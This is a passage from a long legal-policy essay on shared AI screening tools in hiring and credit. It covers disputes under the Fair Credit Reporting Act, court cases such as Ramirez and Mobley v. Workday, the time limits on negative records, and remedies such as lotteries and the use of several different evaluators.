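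A shared evaluator can therefore spread a correction as widely as it spreads a mistake. This is probably the best reason for a dispute process for AI vendors. It applies most strongly to the people most at risk of systemic rejection, because they have the most applications still to make.

Even if the insurer learns from the correction that it rejected Ann over a debt she had settled, it can still give the job to someone else. The correction also may not reach the other bureaus. The card company must tell them if it finds a mistake, but if it doesn't reply to the dispute, the bureau deletes the debt without anyone having found a mistake. The same debt may then stay on Ann's other reports.

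### Four complaints about an AI evaluator

Suppose Ann next applies to ten employers that all use one vendor's screening software. She gets a low score from each, and she has the same right to see and dispute information as she had with the bureau. What she could achieve depends on what went wrong:

| Ann's complaint | Who could check it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The software has the wrong end date for her last job | The vendor | Her résumé, a payslip or a letter from her former employer |
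| It has labelled her an introvert | The vendor, in part | The text that led to the label |
| Her score is too low, though every fact is right | The vendor, for the calculation; the employer, for the job requirements | A rerun of her score; results for many other applicants |
| The model has a fault | The vendor or the foundation model provider | Comparisons across many people and versions of the model |

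The dispute over the wrong date is ordinary, and easier to settle than the one about her debt. If the résumé gives 2021 and the stored profile gives 2019, the vendor can see its mistake without asking anyone. If the date came from an old web page, the vendor can ask Ann's former employer, or delete the date if nobody can confirm it. It should then recalculate all ten scores, because the false two-year gap may have lowered each of them. The correction will also apply to Ann's later applications if the vendor keeps one profile of her. But if its software rereads her résumé for each application, it could repeat the mistake, much as a deleted debt can reappear when a new furnisher reports it.

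The label "introvert" is much harder to dispute. Ann might never see it, because the vendor could argue that it is a prediction, which an agency need not disclose. If she did see it, the vendor could check whether the text behind it was about her, but not whether she is an introvert. The Act, read literally, might then favour Ann, because a bureau must delete an item that it cannot verify. The vendor would answer that it had claimed only that its software drew this conclusion, and that it had verified this, much as a card company confirms a debt from its own records. A court might also decide that an inference isn't the kind of item the Act lets people dispute, especially under the Second Circuit's test of ready verification. A law for AI vendors would have to settle these questions explicitly. It could sensibly require a vendor to either show the factual basis for a label about someone's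 character or remove the label.

A dispute process handles Ann's third complaint worst. The vendor could confirm that the software had worked as designed and that its predictions were right on average, but Ann would still have the same low score at all ten employers. An employer might have more to examine than the vendor, because the mistake could be in its own requirements, such as asking for ten years' experience in a job that someone could learn in two. The most useful remedy for Ann would be for a person at the employer to read her application without seeing the score, but the dispute section does not require that.

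To Ann, a fault in the model would look like the third complaint. Suppose an update made the software count part-time work as unemployment. Ann would see only a low score, as borrowers did during Equifax's coding error in 2022. If the vendor looked only at her case, it might rerun the same faulty software and get the same result. To find the fault, it would have to compare the old and new versions on thousands of profiles, or notice that many of the people filing disputes had worked part-time. Even then, a dispute process built like the Act's would correct scores only for the people who had complained. A separate duty would have to require the vendor to recalculate everyone's scores and tell the employers concerned.

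The vendor might also be unable to fix the fault if it lies in another company's foundation model. The Act has a rule for resellers in a similar position, such as AppFolio when it sold reports based on CoreLogic's records. A reseller has five business days to determine whether it caused the error. If it did not, it must pass the dispute and all relevant information to the agency that supplied the data. A vendor could do the same with a model provider. Its complaint would need to include test cases that reproduce the fault, because Ann's résumé and score alone would give the provider very little to investigate.

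AI vendors could also handle the waiting period better than credit bureaus do. While the vendor checked the date, it could calculate Ann's score without the date and send employers that score. This would be close to the block-first rule in *Kaplan*, but it wouldn't hide the rest of her profile. An applicant could abuse this by disputing every unfavourable fact just before applying, so it would work best for disputes that come with a document.

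### Whether the model's own explanation would help

A language model can write a fluent paragraph about why Ann scored 2, which could help her a great deal with the first complaint. If the paragraph mentioned a two-year gap in her career, she would know that the software had the wrong date. It could also show that the vendor had labelled her an introvert, which she might not discover otherwise.

But such a paragraph is not a reason code. The reasons in the simple credit score above come from the points that Ann lost. A language model produces its explanation as more text, which may give a plausible reason for a low score without giving the one that lowered this score. The risk is greatest when the model has a fault. If the software miscounted Ann's part-time work, its explanation might cite her lack of leadership experience instead, and she would spend her time disputing the wrong thing.

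The vendor can test an explanation. If the model gives the gap as a reason for the low score, the vendor can remove it from a copy of Ann's profile and score the copy several times. A consistent rise from 2 to 3.5 would be good evidence that the gap mattered. If the score stayed at 2, the explanation would be wrong or at least incomplete, because another weakness might be enough to keep the score down. A vendor could run such tests routinely and send Ann the changes that made the most difference. That would be much closer to the key factors that borrowers get.

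To do this months later, the vendor would need its own equivalent of FICO's frozen file. If it asked today's model to explain last spring's score, it would get a new explanation written after the decision. Ann would also need a list of the facts the software used, to compare with her own documents. That list would help her more than any explanation with the complaint she is most likely to win.

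## Who can be held liable for a shared evaluator

If a vendor ignores Ann's dispute, the Act largely leaves it to her to sue. What she can recover depends on how badly the vendor behaved and, in federal court, on whether she can show that its conduct harmed her.

### Small sums, multiplied

A company that breaches the Act through carelessness owes the person actual damages, such as lost wages, plus reasonable legal fees. For wilful breaches, the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for willful noncompliance* adds punitive damages and lets the person claim between $100 and $1,000 instead of proving a loss. Congress added this option in 1996.

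Statutory damages matter most when one fault affects many people. Suppose an update makes a vendor's software count part-time work as unemployment, which lowers the scores of 500,000 applicants. If 5,000 of them miss out on a job and lose $2,640 each, as David Alan Smith did, they lose $13.2 million in total. But each would have to prove that an employer would otherwise have hired them, and few would do that for $2,640. If the breach was wilful, one class action could claim between $50 million and $500 million for all 500,000 applicants. That risk gives a vendor good reason to spend $1 million on testing its updates.

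The same arithmetic can lead to penalties for trivial mistakes. After Congress told shops in 2003 to keep card expiry dates off receipts, people filed hundreds of lawsuits against shops that had shortened the card number but printed the date. None of the lawsuits alleged any harm to a customer's identity. In 2008 Congress declared retroactively that those shops had not acted wilfully.

A person must sue within two years of discovering a breach and within five years of the breach, according to the U.S. Code's *Civil liability for negligent noncompliance*. An applicant who learns in 2032 about a report from 2026 is too late to sue. People also can't sue over every breach. Since the 2003 amendments, most courts have held that only public authorities can enforce section 1681m, which requires a notice after a rejection. The same is true of a furnisher's general duty to report accurately, so Ann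 could sue her card company only for mishandling a dispute that the bureau had passed on.

### When a breach is wilful

Charles Burr and Shannon Massey sued the insurer Safeco for using their credit reports to set their premiums without telling them. Safeco thought it had to give notice only when it raised an existing customer's premium, not when it quoted a first price. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Safeco Insurance Co. of America v. Burr* (2007) that Safeco had misread the Fair Credit Reporting Act but had not wilfully violated it.

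The Court held that a wilful breach includes a reckless one, but that a company is not reckless if its reading of the law, though wrong, was not "objectively unreasonable". Safeco's reading had some basis in the law's wording and had persuaded a trial judge. No appeals court had ruled on the question, and the FTC had given no authoritative guidance.

This rule gives the most protection to companies using new technology. Eightfold, for example, could be found to be a consumer reporting agency and still owe no fixed sums, because the law on that question is unsettled in the Ninth Circuit. Once an appeals court settles it, later vendors will find it harder to argue that the law was unclear. The rule gives less protection to a company that understood its duties and ran an obvious risk of breaching them.

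The Court also narrowed the duty to give notice, holding that an insurer owes notice only if the credit report led to a higher price than a "neutral" score would have. Suppose an insurer charges $900 with an excellent score, $1,100 with a neutral one and $1,300 with a poor one. A customer who deserves the $900 price but pays $1,100 because of a false late payment gets no notice. The Court accepted this gap because it feared that people would ignore notices if nearly everyone received one. Justice John Paul Stevens objected that a company can choose its own neutral score and set it low. In hiring, an employer could similarly argue that it would have rejected an applicant without the vendor's score. That claim is hard to check if the employer never read the application without the score.

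### *Spokeo*, *Ramirez* and concrete harm

Even for a wilful breach, a federal court can award damages only if the breach caused a "concrete" harm. The Supreme Court applied this requirement to the Act in *Spokeo v. Robins* in 2016. Thomas Robins complained that a people-search website wrongly described him as married, well-off and the holder of a graduate degree. The Court sent the case back to the Ninth Circuit to decide whether this was a concrete harm, and in 2017 the Ninth Circuit decided that it was.

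The U.S. Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021) made the requirement much stricter for class actions. In February 2011, Sergio Ramirez tried to buy a car at a Nissan dealership, and the dealer ran a credit check. TransUnion's report carried an alert that his name matched one on a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. TransUnion's software had compared only first and last names. A salesman told Ramirez that Nissan would not sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name.

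The next day, Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The copy it sent left out the alert. A separate letter mentioned the alert but did not include the required summary of his rights. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

He then sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had received similar letters between January and July 2011. A jury awarded each of them $984.22 in statutory damages, close to the maximum, and $6,353.08 in punitive damages. The awards totaled more than $60 million. The Ninth Circuit reduced the punitive damages, which brought the total down to about $40 million.

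The Supreme Court held, five to four, that most of the class could not recover anything. Both sides had agreed before the trial that TransUnion had sent reports on only 1,853 class members to potential creditors during those seven months. The Court found that those people had suffered a harm much like defamation, even though the alert called them only a "potential match". It compared the other 6,332 files to an insulting letter left in the writer's desk drawer. Only Ramirez could recover on the claims about TransUnion's letters to the class, since nobody had shown that other members had even opened theirs.

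The plaintiffs replied that the law let them claim for 46 months, and that TransUnion had probably sent many of the other reports in the remaining 39. A rough calculation supports them. The agreed figures give a 23% chance that a report went out in seven months, and at that rate the chance over 46 months would be about 81%. The true figure was probably lower, because people often request their file when they are about to borrow, so those seven months may have been unusually busy. The Court called the argument serious but said the plaintiffs should have proved at trial which reports TransUnion had sent.

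TransUnion settled for $9 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *TransUnion Reaches $9 Million Deal in Terrorist Watch List Suit* (2022). The reduced award would have given almost exactly that amount to the 1,853 class members alone, but the other class members could also share the settlement if they filed a claim. Top Class Actions (2022) reported a projected payment of over $1,900 per participant. The settlement received final approval in December 2022, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Ramirez Case Reaches Final Approval of Class Settlement* (2023).

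Under *Ramirez*, a false date in an AI vendor's stored profile would generally give an applicant no federal claim for damages until the vendor used it in something it sent to an employer. If the employer's system then rejected everyone who scored below 3 without anyone opening the reports, the vendor could cite a footnote in which the Court observed that defamation generally requires evidence that someone read a document and did not merely process it. The applicant could answer that losing a job is a concrete harm whether or not anyone read the report, but would then have to prove the loss.

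### California's divided courts

The Act lets people sue in federal or state court, but the Constitution's requirement of concrete harm binds only federal courts. In *California Courts of Appeal Split on State Law Standing Requirement*, Fliegel and Simons (2026), lawyers at a firm that represents employers, Littler, report that plaintiffs have brought or kept more of these cases in state court since *Spokeo*.

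California's appeal courts disagree about whether the Act itself requires a plaintiff to have been harmed. In *Limon v. Circle K* (2022), the Fifth District held that it does, and the state's Supreme Court declined to review the decision (Law360, 2023). *Muha v. Experian* (2024), which concerned a missing notice of people's rights, followed *Limon*. The First District disagreed in *Askins v. CRST Expedited, Inc.* on June 4, 2026.

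When Terry Askins applied to CRST, a trucking company, it gave him a background-check notice mixed with other material instead of on its own. The First District held that he did not need to show that this had harmed him. It relied mainly on the wording of the Act, which offers either "actual damages" or "damages" of $100 to $1,000. If both required proof of a loss, the second option would add little. The section on negligence mentions only actual damages. The court in *Limon* had relied on a 2019 legal dictionary that defined damages as compensation for a loss. The First District preferred the 1990 edition, which was current when Congress added the fixed sums. That edition's definition allowed for damages without a provable loss.

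The First District has the better argument on the wording, and several federal appeals courts read the section the same way. But until the California Supreme Court settles the question, the state's trial courts can choose which decision to follow. That may still matter for *Kistler*, which began in a county within the First District, because a federal court that found no concrete harm would normally send the case back to the state court there instead of ending it.

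The state's own reporting law is more generous to plaintiffs. In *Yeh v. Barrington*, tenants sued a landlord under that law even though they had got their apartments and did not allege that the information about them was wrong. The appeal court let them seek $10,000 each without proof of harm, according to Duane Morris' *No Actual Harm Required* (2026). The law does not allow that sum in class actions, so each person has to claim it individually.

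### Limits on defamation suits and state laws

The harm in *Ramirez* counted because it resembled defamation, yet the Act largely prevents people from suing for defamation. In 1970 Congress gave people access to their files and, in return, protected agencies, their customers and furnishers from many lawsuits over what those disclosures revealed. Section 1681h(e) bars such suits for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence unless the company gave false information with malice or wilful intent to injure.

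A vendor that persuades a court it is not a consumer reporting agency loses an agency's protection against defamation suits. An applicant could sue it over a false statement, such as one attributing another man's conviction to him. The applicant would struggle to sue over a score of 2 out of 5, because defamation requires a false statement of fact and a court may treat a score as an opinion.

The Act also restricts state law. States may generally add protections that do not conflict with it, but section 1681t reserves certain subjects for federal law, including what reports contain, dispute deadlines and most duties of furnishers. In 2022 the CFPB interpreted these reserved subjects narrowly, which left states more room. In October 2025 it replaced that reading with a much broader one. Courts do not have to follow either interpretation. If a vendor's scores are not consumer reports, a state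 law about them is less likely to fall within the reserved subjects.

### Regulators and state attorneys general

A regulator can pursue a breach on behalf of people who cannot recover damages themselves, such as the 6,332. The FTC can seek up to $2,500 per violation, before adjustment for inflation, but only for knowing violations that form a pattern or practice. RealPage's $3 million settlement equals the maximum penalty for 1,200 violations, a small number for a company that screened tenants nationally for more than five years.

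The CFPB has scaled back its oversight since early 2025. It withdrew its guidance on algorithmic scores and name-only matching, and an April 2025 memo to staff set out plans to halve examinations and leave more enforcement to the states. It did, however, continue its case against Experian. Withdrawing the guidance makes private lawsuits more likely, according to the National Law Review's *AI Hiring Under Fire* (2026), because applicants can still argue for the same reading of the Act. There may be more lawsuits, but under *Safeco* the lack of guidance also makes it harder for applicants to win the fixed sums.

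The FTC's powers under the Act have not changed, and state attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. They can also use state law, as New York and Pennsylvania did over Equifax's coding error. In July 2025 Massachusetts settled with Earnest, a student lender, for $2.5 million over claims that included discrimination by its automated lending model. A state can therefore act when federal agencies do not, but its settlement usually compensates only its own residents, even if a vendor's mistake affects applicants in every state.

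### *Mobley v. Workday*

Plaintiffs can also sue a vendor under discrimination law, whether or not the vendor is a consumer reporting agency. They can allege disparate treatment, meaning intentional discrimination, or disparate impact, meaning that a practice puts a protected group, such as Black or older applicants, at a disadvantage without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a finance degree, says he has anxiety and depression. He applied to more than 100 jobs through Workday's software from 2017 onwards and says every employer rejected him. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. He also says many applications included a Workday test that people with his conditions were likely to do worse on.

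Workday is not the employer, so Judge Rita Lin first had to decide whether discrimination law could apply to it. In July 2024 she rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds workers for employers. But she accepted that it could be the employers' agent (Karasik, Maatman and Schaller, 2024, *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit*). Employers had allegedly let Workday's software reject applicants or move them forward, which is traditionally an employer's job. If handing over that job removed liability, companies could avoid discrimination law by buying software.

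Lin let the disparate-impact claims continue and dismissed the intentional discrimination claims. It helped Mobley that he described more than 100 rejections with Workday as the "common denominator", because a single rejection could have many explanations. The pattern supports an inference but doesn't prove his claims, since an applicant can also be rejected everywhere for good reasons. Lin was deciding only whether his claims were plausible.

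In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval to a nationwide collective action over age discrimination, which could cover millions of applicants over 40. Each person has to opt in, unlike in most class actions for damages. Workday can later ask the court to break up the group if its members' situations are too different.

Workday then argued that California's discrimination law did not cover people outside the state who applied for jobs elsewhere. At a hearing in June 2026, Lin called the argument "odd", because it could subject the company to the laws of all 50 states and of other countries, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. On June 22 she ruled that California law could apply to these applicants because Workday had allegedly taken part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. This could be the most important ruling in the case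 so far for a vendor with customers around the world.

The judge also allowed a claim to proceed that Workday's software uses employment gaps as a sign of disability, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday denies the allegations and says its tools assess only qualifications, do not make hiring decisions and undergo rigorous testing.

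An employer can be liable even when its vendor is liable too. California rules in force since October 2025 hold employers responsible for discrimination by the tools they use, according to Holland & Hart's *California's AI Hiring Rules Are Now in Effect* (2026). Their contract with the vendor often leaves employers to pay most of the cost. The National Law Review reports that 88% of AI vendors cap their own liability, often at the customer's monthly fee, and only 17% promise that their product complies with regulations.

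### *Louis v. SafeRent*

Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a housing voucher that would have paid most of her rent. The landlord turned her down because of her score from SafeRent, formerly CoreLogic's tenant-screening business, even though she had a reference for about 16 years of on-time rent payments. She and another applicant alleged that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic renters by counting debts unrelated to rent while ignoring vouchers.

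SafeRent argued that it was not the landlord and had not made the decision. In July 2023 Judge Angel Kelley let the Fair Housing Act claim continue because that law is not limited to landlords. SafeRent later settled for about $2.3 million, including legal fees, without admitting wrongdoing, and the court approved the settlement in November 2024. The company also agreed that for five years it would not score applicants with vouchers unless an independent organisation had validated the score for them.

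That promise may be worth more to renters than the money. Louis did not need to prove that any fact in her report was false, because her complaint was about how SafeRent weighed the facts. The dispute process in the Fair Credit Reporting Act would have given her no way to change that weighting. But the case settled, so no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

### The federal move against disparate impact

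A disparate-impact case about hiring usually has three steps. The applicants show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The defendant can then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. If it does, the applicants can still win by proposing an equally useful alternative that does less harm. Age cases are harder for applicants because the defendant needs only a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have also held that job applicants cannot bring disparate-impact claims based on age, though those rulings do not bind Judge Lin.

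In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop prioritising disparate-impact enforcement and to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, decided to close pending charges based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. In November the CFPB proposed removing disparate-impact liability from Regulation B.

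An executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment discrimination law in 1991. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact claims in housing in 2015. Private cases such as Mobley's can therefore continue, as can cases under state law. But applicants lose an agency that can investigate before they sue, which matters because the vendor and its customers hold the data needed to show a gap between groups.

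### Two routes for one rejected applicant

Suppose one model has given Ann a low score at ten employers, and all of them have turned her down:

| | Fair Credit Reporting Act | Discrimination law in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| What the vendor has to be | A consumer reporting agency | The employers' agent |
| What has to be wrong | A false or misleading report, or a breach of another duty | A disadvantage to a protected group, or intentional discrimination |
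| Main evidence | Ann's file and documents | Results for many applicants |
| Money for an unintended harm | Actual losses; a fixed sum and punitive damages if the vendor was reckless | Mainly back pay |
| Power to change the model | Limited in private suits; regulators can seek orders | Courts can order changes |

Both routes can apply to the same vendor. It may be a consumer reporting agency because it evaluates applicants for employers, and also the employers' agent because it rejects some of the applicants. Ann could use both routes if a false employment gap had lowered her score and the model also treated gaps in a way that disadvantaged disabled people.

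An advantage of suing the vendor, rather than the employers one by one, is that Ann could combine her chances at all ten. Suppose a correct score would have given her a 15% chance of a job at each. She could not show that any one employer would probably have hired her. But if the ten decisions were otherwise independent, her chance of at least one offer would have been 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, so the vendor's error probably kept her from getting a job. A court would have to accept combining the chances this way. The employers' decisions would also probably be correlated, which would lower the figure to about 57% if the correlation were 0.2.

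The fixed sums may not increase with the number of rejections. The National Law Review describes them as $100 to $1,000 for each wilful violation, which might allow Ann to claim ten times. But the Act refers to the amount a company owes "that consumer", and the jury in *Ramirez* awarded one sum per person even though it found three kinds of breach. If courts limit Ann to one sum, a vendor owes her no more in fixed damages for spoiling ten applications than for spoiling one.

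Neither route helps someone whose facts are correct, whose vendor followed the Act's procedures and whose low score has nothing to do with race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. The model may undervalue an unusual career. Discrimination law addresses differences between groups, but as Bommasani and colleagues' results on census data suggest, much shared failure may affect individuals without producing a gap between racial groups.

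## When accurate information still shuts people out

Suppose the credit bureau's entry about Ann had been right, and she never paid or settled her $3,000 card debt. The bureau's procedures worked, the insurer sent her a copy of the report, and the card company truthfully confirmed the debt when she disputed it. Nobody has breached the Act, but every lender and employer that orders her report can turn her down because of the same entry. An applicant is in much the same position if a vendor's software reads her résumé correctly but the model gives careers like hers a low score.

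The Act has essentially one tool for such cases, which is to make agencies drop true information after some years.

### Seven years, ten years or never

Section 1681c of the U.S. Code sets these limits on what a report may contain:

| Item | Limit |
|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | 10 years |
| Debt in collection or written off | 7 years, starting 180 days after the borrower fell behind |
| Lawsuit, civil judgment or arrest | 7 years, or until the statute of limitations expires if that is later |
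| Criminal conviction | None |
| Most other adverse items | 7 years |

Congress has both tightened and loosened the limits. In 1978 it cut the bankruptcy limit from 14 years to 10, and in 1998 it abolished the seven-year limit on convictions. Under the Act, an agency can now report a 30-year-old conviction to every employer that asks.

The limits also don't apply to a report for a loan or life insurance policy of $150,000 or more, or for a job that pays $75,000 or more. Congress last raised those thresholds in 1996, from $50,000 and $20,000, and inflation has since brought many ordinary mortgages and professional jobs above them. The senior product manager jobs that Kistler applied for at PayPal probably meet the salary threshold.

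Nobody seems to have derived the number seven from evidence. Consumerist's *Why Does Negative Info Linger On Your Credit Report* (2014) retells a journalist's search for its origin. Most people in the industry had no idea, and someone at Experian suggested the Book of Deuteronomy, which commands the forgiveness of debts every seven years. A congressional staffer eventually traced the figure to negotiations between the House and the Senate. Other countries have settled on quite different periods. Most negative entries last three years in Sweden, six in Britain and Canada, and 15 in Brazil, according to Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2019), in *Bad Credit, No Problem?*

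The case for having some time limit on negative entries is stronger than the case for any particular length. A person who defaulted during an illness may be a safe borrower a few years later, but without a limit the default would stay on their record for life. A limit also applies at the shared source, so it reaches every deployer at once, as a correction does.

### Who pays for a deleted record

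When a credit bureau deletes a true record, lenders may charge other borrowers more to cover the risk they can no longer see. Suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. Twenty of them have an old default on file and a 20% risk of defaulting again, while the other 80 have a 5% risk. A lender that loses the whole loan when someone defaults, and has no other costs, breaks even by charging $250 in interest to those with a default and about $53 to the rest. If the bureau deletes the old defaults, the lender can't tell the two groups apart, so it charges everyone about $87 based on their average risk of 8%. Some of the safer borrowers may then decide not to borrow, which would push the price up further.

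The bureaus ran something close to this experiment in July 2017, when they removed all public records except bankruptcies from US credit reports. A year later, people who had lost a record were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card and 0.5 points more likely to have a car loan, according to the abstract of *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (Fulford and Nagypál, 2020). Their card limits rose by 6%, and so did their card debt. Among people who had never had a record, credit shifted from parts of the market where such records had been common to parts where they had been rare. A clean file had presumably helped most those people whom lenders would otherwise have suspected, so the removal hurt some people who resembled those it helped.

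The economist Seth Zimmerman, who studied the deletion of credit records with three colleagues, warns in Chicago Booth's *Why Wiping People's Credit History Hurts the Most Vulnerable* that policies restricting information often hurt the kinds of people they are meant to help. *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets* is more favourable to deletion, finding that removing past bankruptcies from credit reports substantially benefits the people concerned with little loss of social welfare. Both can be true because much of a small total loss can still fall on the borrowers least able to bear it.

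### What changes when the record disappears

Dobbie and colleagues relied on a difference in how long two kinds of personal bankruptcy stay on credit reports. Under Chapter 7, people give up some of their assets and have most of their debts cancelled. Under Chapter 13, they keep most of their assets and repay part of what they owe over three to five years. The Act lets both stay on a report for ten years, but the three big bureaus voluntarily remove Chapter 13 bankruptcies after seven. The researchers compared the two groups around the seven-year mark, when only the Chapter 13 group had the bankruptcy removed from their reports. Until then, the two groups' credit, jobs and pay had followed nearly identical paths.

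The Swedish study relies on a change in how officials read the law. Sweden deletes records of unpaid debts after three years, but until October 2003 the credit registries waited until the end of the third calendar year. From then on they deleted each record three years to the day after registering it. Someone who defaulted in February 2000 therefore had a bad record for about three years and eight months, while someone who defaulted in February 2001 had one for exactly three years. For people who defaulted late in the year, there was little or no difference between 2000 and 2001 in how long the record lasted.

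*The Labor Market Effects of Credit Market Information* (Bos, Breza and Liberman, 2016) compares early and late defaulters from both years, before and after the deletions. None of the defaulters could have timed a default to benefit from the change, because the government had not yet announced it.

| | United States | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| What disappeared | A bankruptcy, after seven years | A flag for any unpaid debt, after three to four years |
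| People studied | About 300,000 in credit data and 3.5 million in tax data | 15,232 people who had used pawnshops |
| Credit | Card limits up by $1,328, or 48%, after three years | Up by $236 for each year sooner |
| Employment | Up by 0.2 percentage points after three years | Up by 2.8 points in the year of deletion |
| Earnings | No increase above 0.4% | Up by about $1,050 a year, or 7%, for each year sooner |

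In the United States, deletion greatly improved people's access to credit but had almost no effect on their work. In Sweden, the effect on wages was about four times the effect on credit.

Dobbie and colleagues think the main reason is that debt trouble is much rarer in Sweden, which makes a bad record there a worse sign. In surveys from 2007 and 2008, about 21% of American households were late on debt payments, while fewer than 1% of Swedish households were behind on a mortgage. But the studies differ in other ways. The Swedish records were half as old, and the people they covered were poor and often out of work. Neither study shows what would happen if American employers stopped seeing recent defaults.

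Bos and colleagues found signs that employers, rather than a lack of credit, had been keeping people out of work. If households had lacked the money to look for work, deletion might also have changed the income of a person's spouse, but it had no detectable effect. Swedish banks can see how many unpaid debts someone has, while employers see only whether there is at least one. After deletion, credit rose only for people with many debts on file, but employment rose about equally for those with many and those with few. Employers had apparently treated one unpaid bill like a long history of default, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. A vendor that reduces a detailed profile to "do not recommend" could lead deployers to make the same mistake.

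Dobbie and colleagues also tested whether bankruptcies were still informative after deletion, when the researchers could see the flags but lenders and employers could not. Among people with similar credit scores, those with a hidden bankruptcy were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people who had never filed, whose rate was 19.3%. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points on a base of 11.7%. The hidden flag predicted almost nothing about employment. Among people in the same industry with similar starting pay, it changed the chance of still being in the same job three years later by at most 0.9 points, from a base of 35.2%.

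Staying in a job is a rough measure of performance that would miss, for example, an employee who stole and was never caught. Still, these results suggest that the time limit on reporting a record should depend on the decision it is used for. A seven-year-old bankruptcy is useful to a mortgage lender and probably close to useless to an employer, yet the Act's exemption lets employers see even older ones when filling well-paid jobs.

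Time limits also suit dated events better than scores. Ann's default has a date from which to count seven years, but a low score for an unusual career doesn't, because the vendor calculates a new one from each application.

### Whether rejection everywhere is a wrong in itself

Whether a low but correctly calculated score needs any remedy is partly a philosophical question. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman argued in 2022 that a single employer's arbitrary decision normally wrongs nobody. An employer that interviews only people in purple shoelaces is foolish, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue its own interests well. Discrimination by race or sex is wrong for other reasons, and so is breaking a promise to judge people by announced criteria.

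Creel and Hellman think the situation changes when one rule governs a whole field of employment or lending. Anyone the rule excludes loses a large share of life's important opportunities, and a harm that large needs a justification, which an arbitrary rule lacks. A rule that predicts performance has some justification because it serves the companies that use it, but Creel and Hellman think this may not be enough when the exclusion is severe. They therefore want decisions to be less uniform, even where the shared rule is a good one.

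The opposing view is that exclusion is wrong only when the rule is mistaken. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that some people, such as would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam, are justifiably rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan go further and reject systemic exclusion as an objection to shared algorithms. On this view, society should make evaluators more accurate and accept the rejections that remain.

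The two sides agree about the unqualified lawyer, because both accept public safety as a strong enough reason. They disagree about people like the 140 loan applicants in the earlier example, who would have repaid but whom a calibrated score put at a 30% risk. The rule is right about their group as a whole but wrong about each of them, and every lender repeats the mistake. Anyone who thinks that only mistaken rules do wrong has to say whether a rule that is accurate about a group but wrong about some of its members counts as mistaken. Improving the score will reduce the number of people wrongly refused, but there will always be some.

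Creel and Hellman's argument doesn't identify who does the wrong. If each employer is free to be arbitrary when it acts alone, it is hard to see how it acquires a duty merely because nine others bought the same software. The vendor is a better candidate, since it sells to all ten and can see the combined effect. The argument works best as a burden of proof that rises with the share of the market a rule controls. By that standard, many lenders can defensibly be cautious about an old bankruptcy, but it is a poor reason for many employers to reject someone.

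### A lottery near the cut-off

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) proposes a remedy in which employers draw lots among applicants close to the cut-off. Suppose an employer has 200 applicants and time for 50 interviews. It interviews the top 25 as usual and draws the other 25 from the next 50 on the list, with somewhat better odds for those ranked higher. The person ranked 60th, who would otherwise have had no chance of an interview, now has a nearly even chance. If ten employers use the same ranking but draw separately, the chance that this person misses out at all ten is well under 1%.

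It is essential that the draws be separate for each employer. If a vendor drew once for each applicant and sent every employer the result, an unlucky draw would count against the applicant with every employer, just as a low shared score would.

The moral argument for a lottery comes from the philosopher John Broome. He holds that people with a slightly weaker claim to something scarce still have a claim, and that giving them a chance at it is the next best thing to satisfying that claim. Another philosopher, Brad Hooker, objected that it would be very unfair if someone with a trivial claim won the draw over someone with an overwhelming one. Jain and colleagues accept this, so their lottery leaves out both the strongest and the weakest candidates.

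A lottery can lower the share of selected people who turn out well. In a simulation with normally distributed claims, a lottery that lowered that share by 2% cut the rate of exclusion by more than 20% when there were at least three decision-makers. On Swiss data about who would remain unemployed for a year, a lottery like the one above lowered the share by 0.8%.

Jain and colleagues got better results with a lottery based on disagreement between versions of a model. They trained 11 versions on different random halves of the data, accepted everyone whom all 11 selected, and filled the remaining places by lottery, with each person's odds depending on how many versions had selected them. With one type of model, this allocated 32% of the places by lottery with a loss of only 0.2%, compared with 0.6% for a lottery of the same size among people near the cut-off. Some of the original ranking's apparent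 precision had come from chance variation in the training data.

An applicant ranked 40th could fairly complain of losing an interview to someone ranked 60th, though that applicant also has nine other draws and can take only one job. More seriously for the people in this section, a lottery near the cut-off doesn't help anyone far below it, and a true record of default or conviction can put someone there at every employer. Lotteries also suit loans less well than jobs, because a lender often has no fixed number of loans to give out. Jain and colleagues rule out lotteries for criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be decided on its own facts.

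### Several independent evaluators

Employers could instead rely on different evaluators, so that someone who does badly with one has a real chance with another. In *Algorithmic Pluralism*, Jain and Suriyakumar (2023) base the case for this on legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's theory of bottlenecks, the narrow points people must pass through to reach many opportunities. They argue that regulators should address the most severe bottlenecks first, so that no set of algorithms severely limits anyone's access to opportunity. Some hiring bottlenecks span many employers. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 companies used algorithms from a single vendor, HireVue, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

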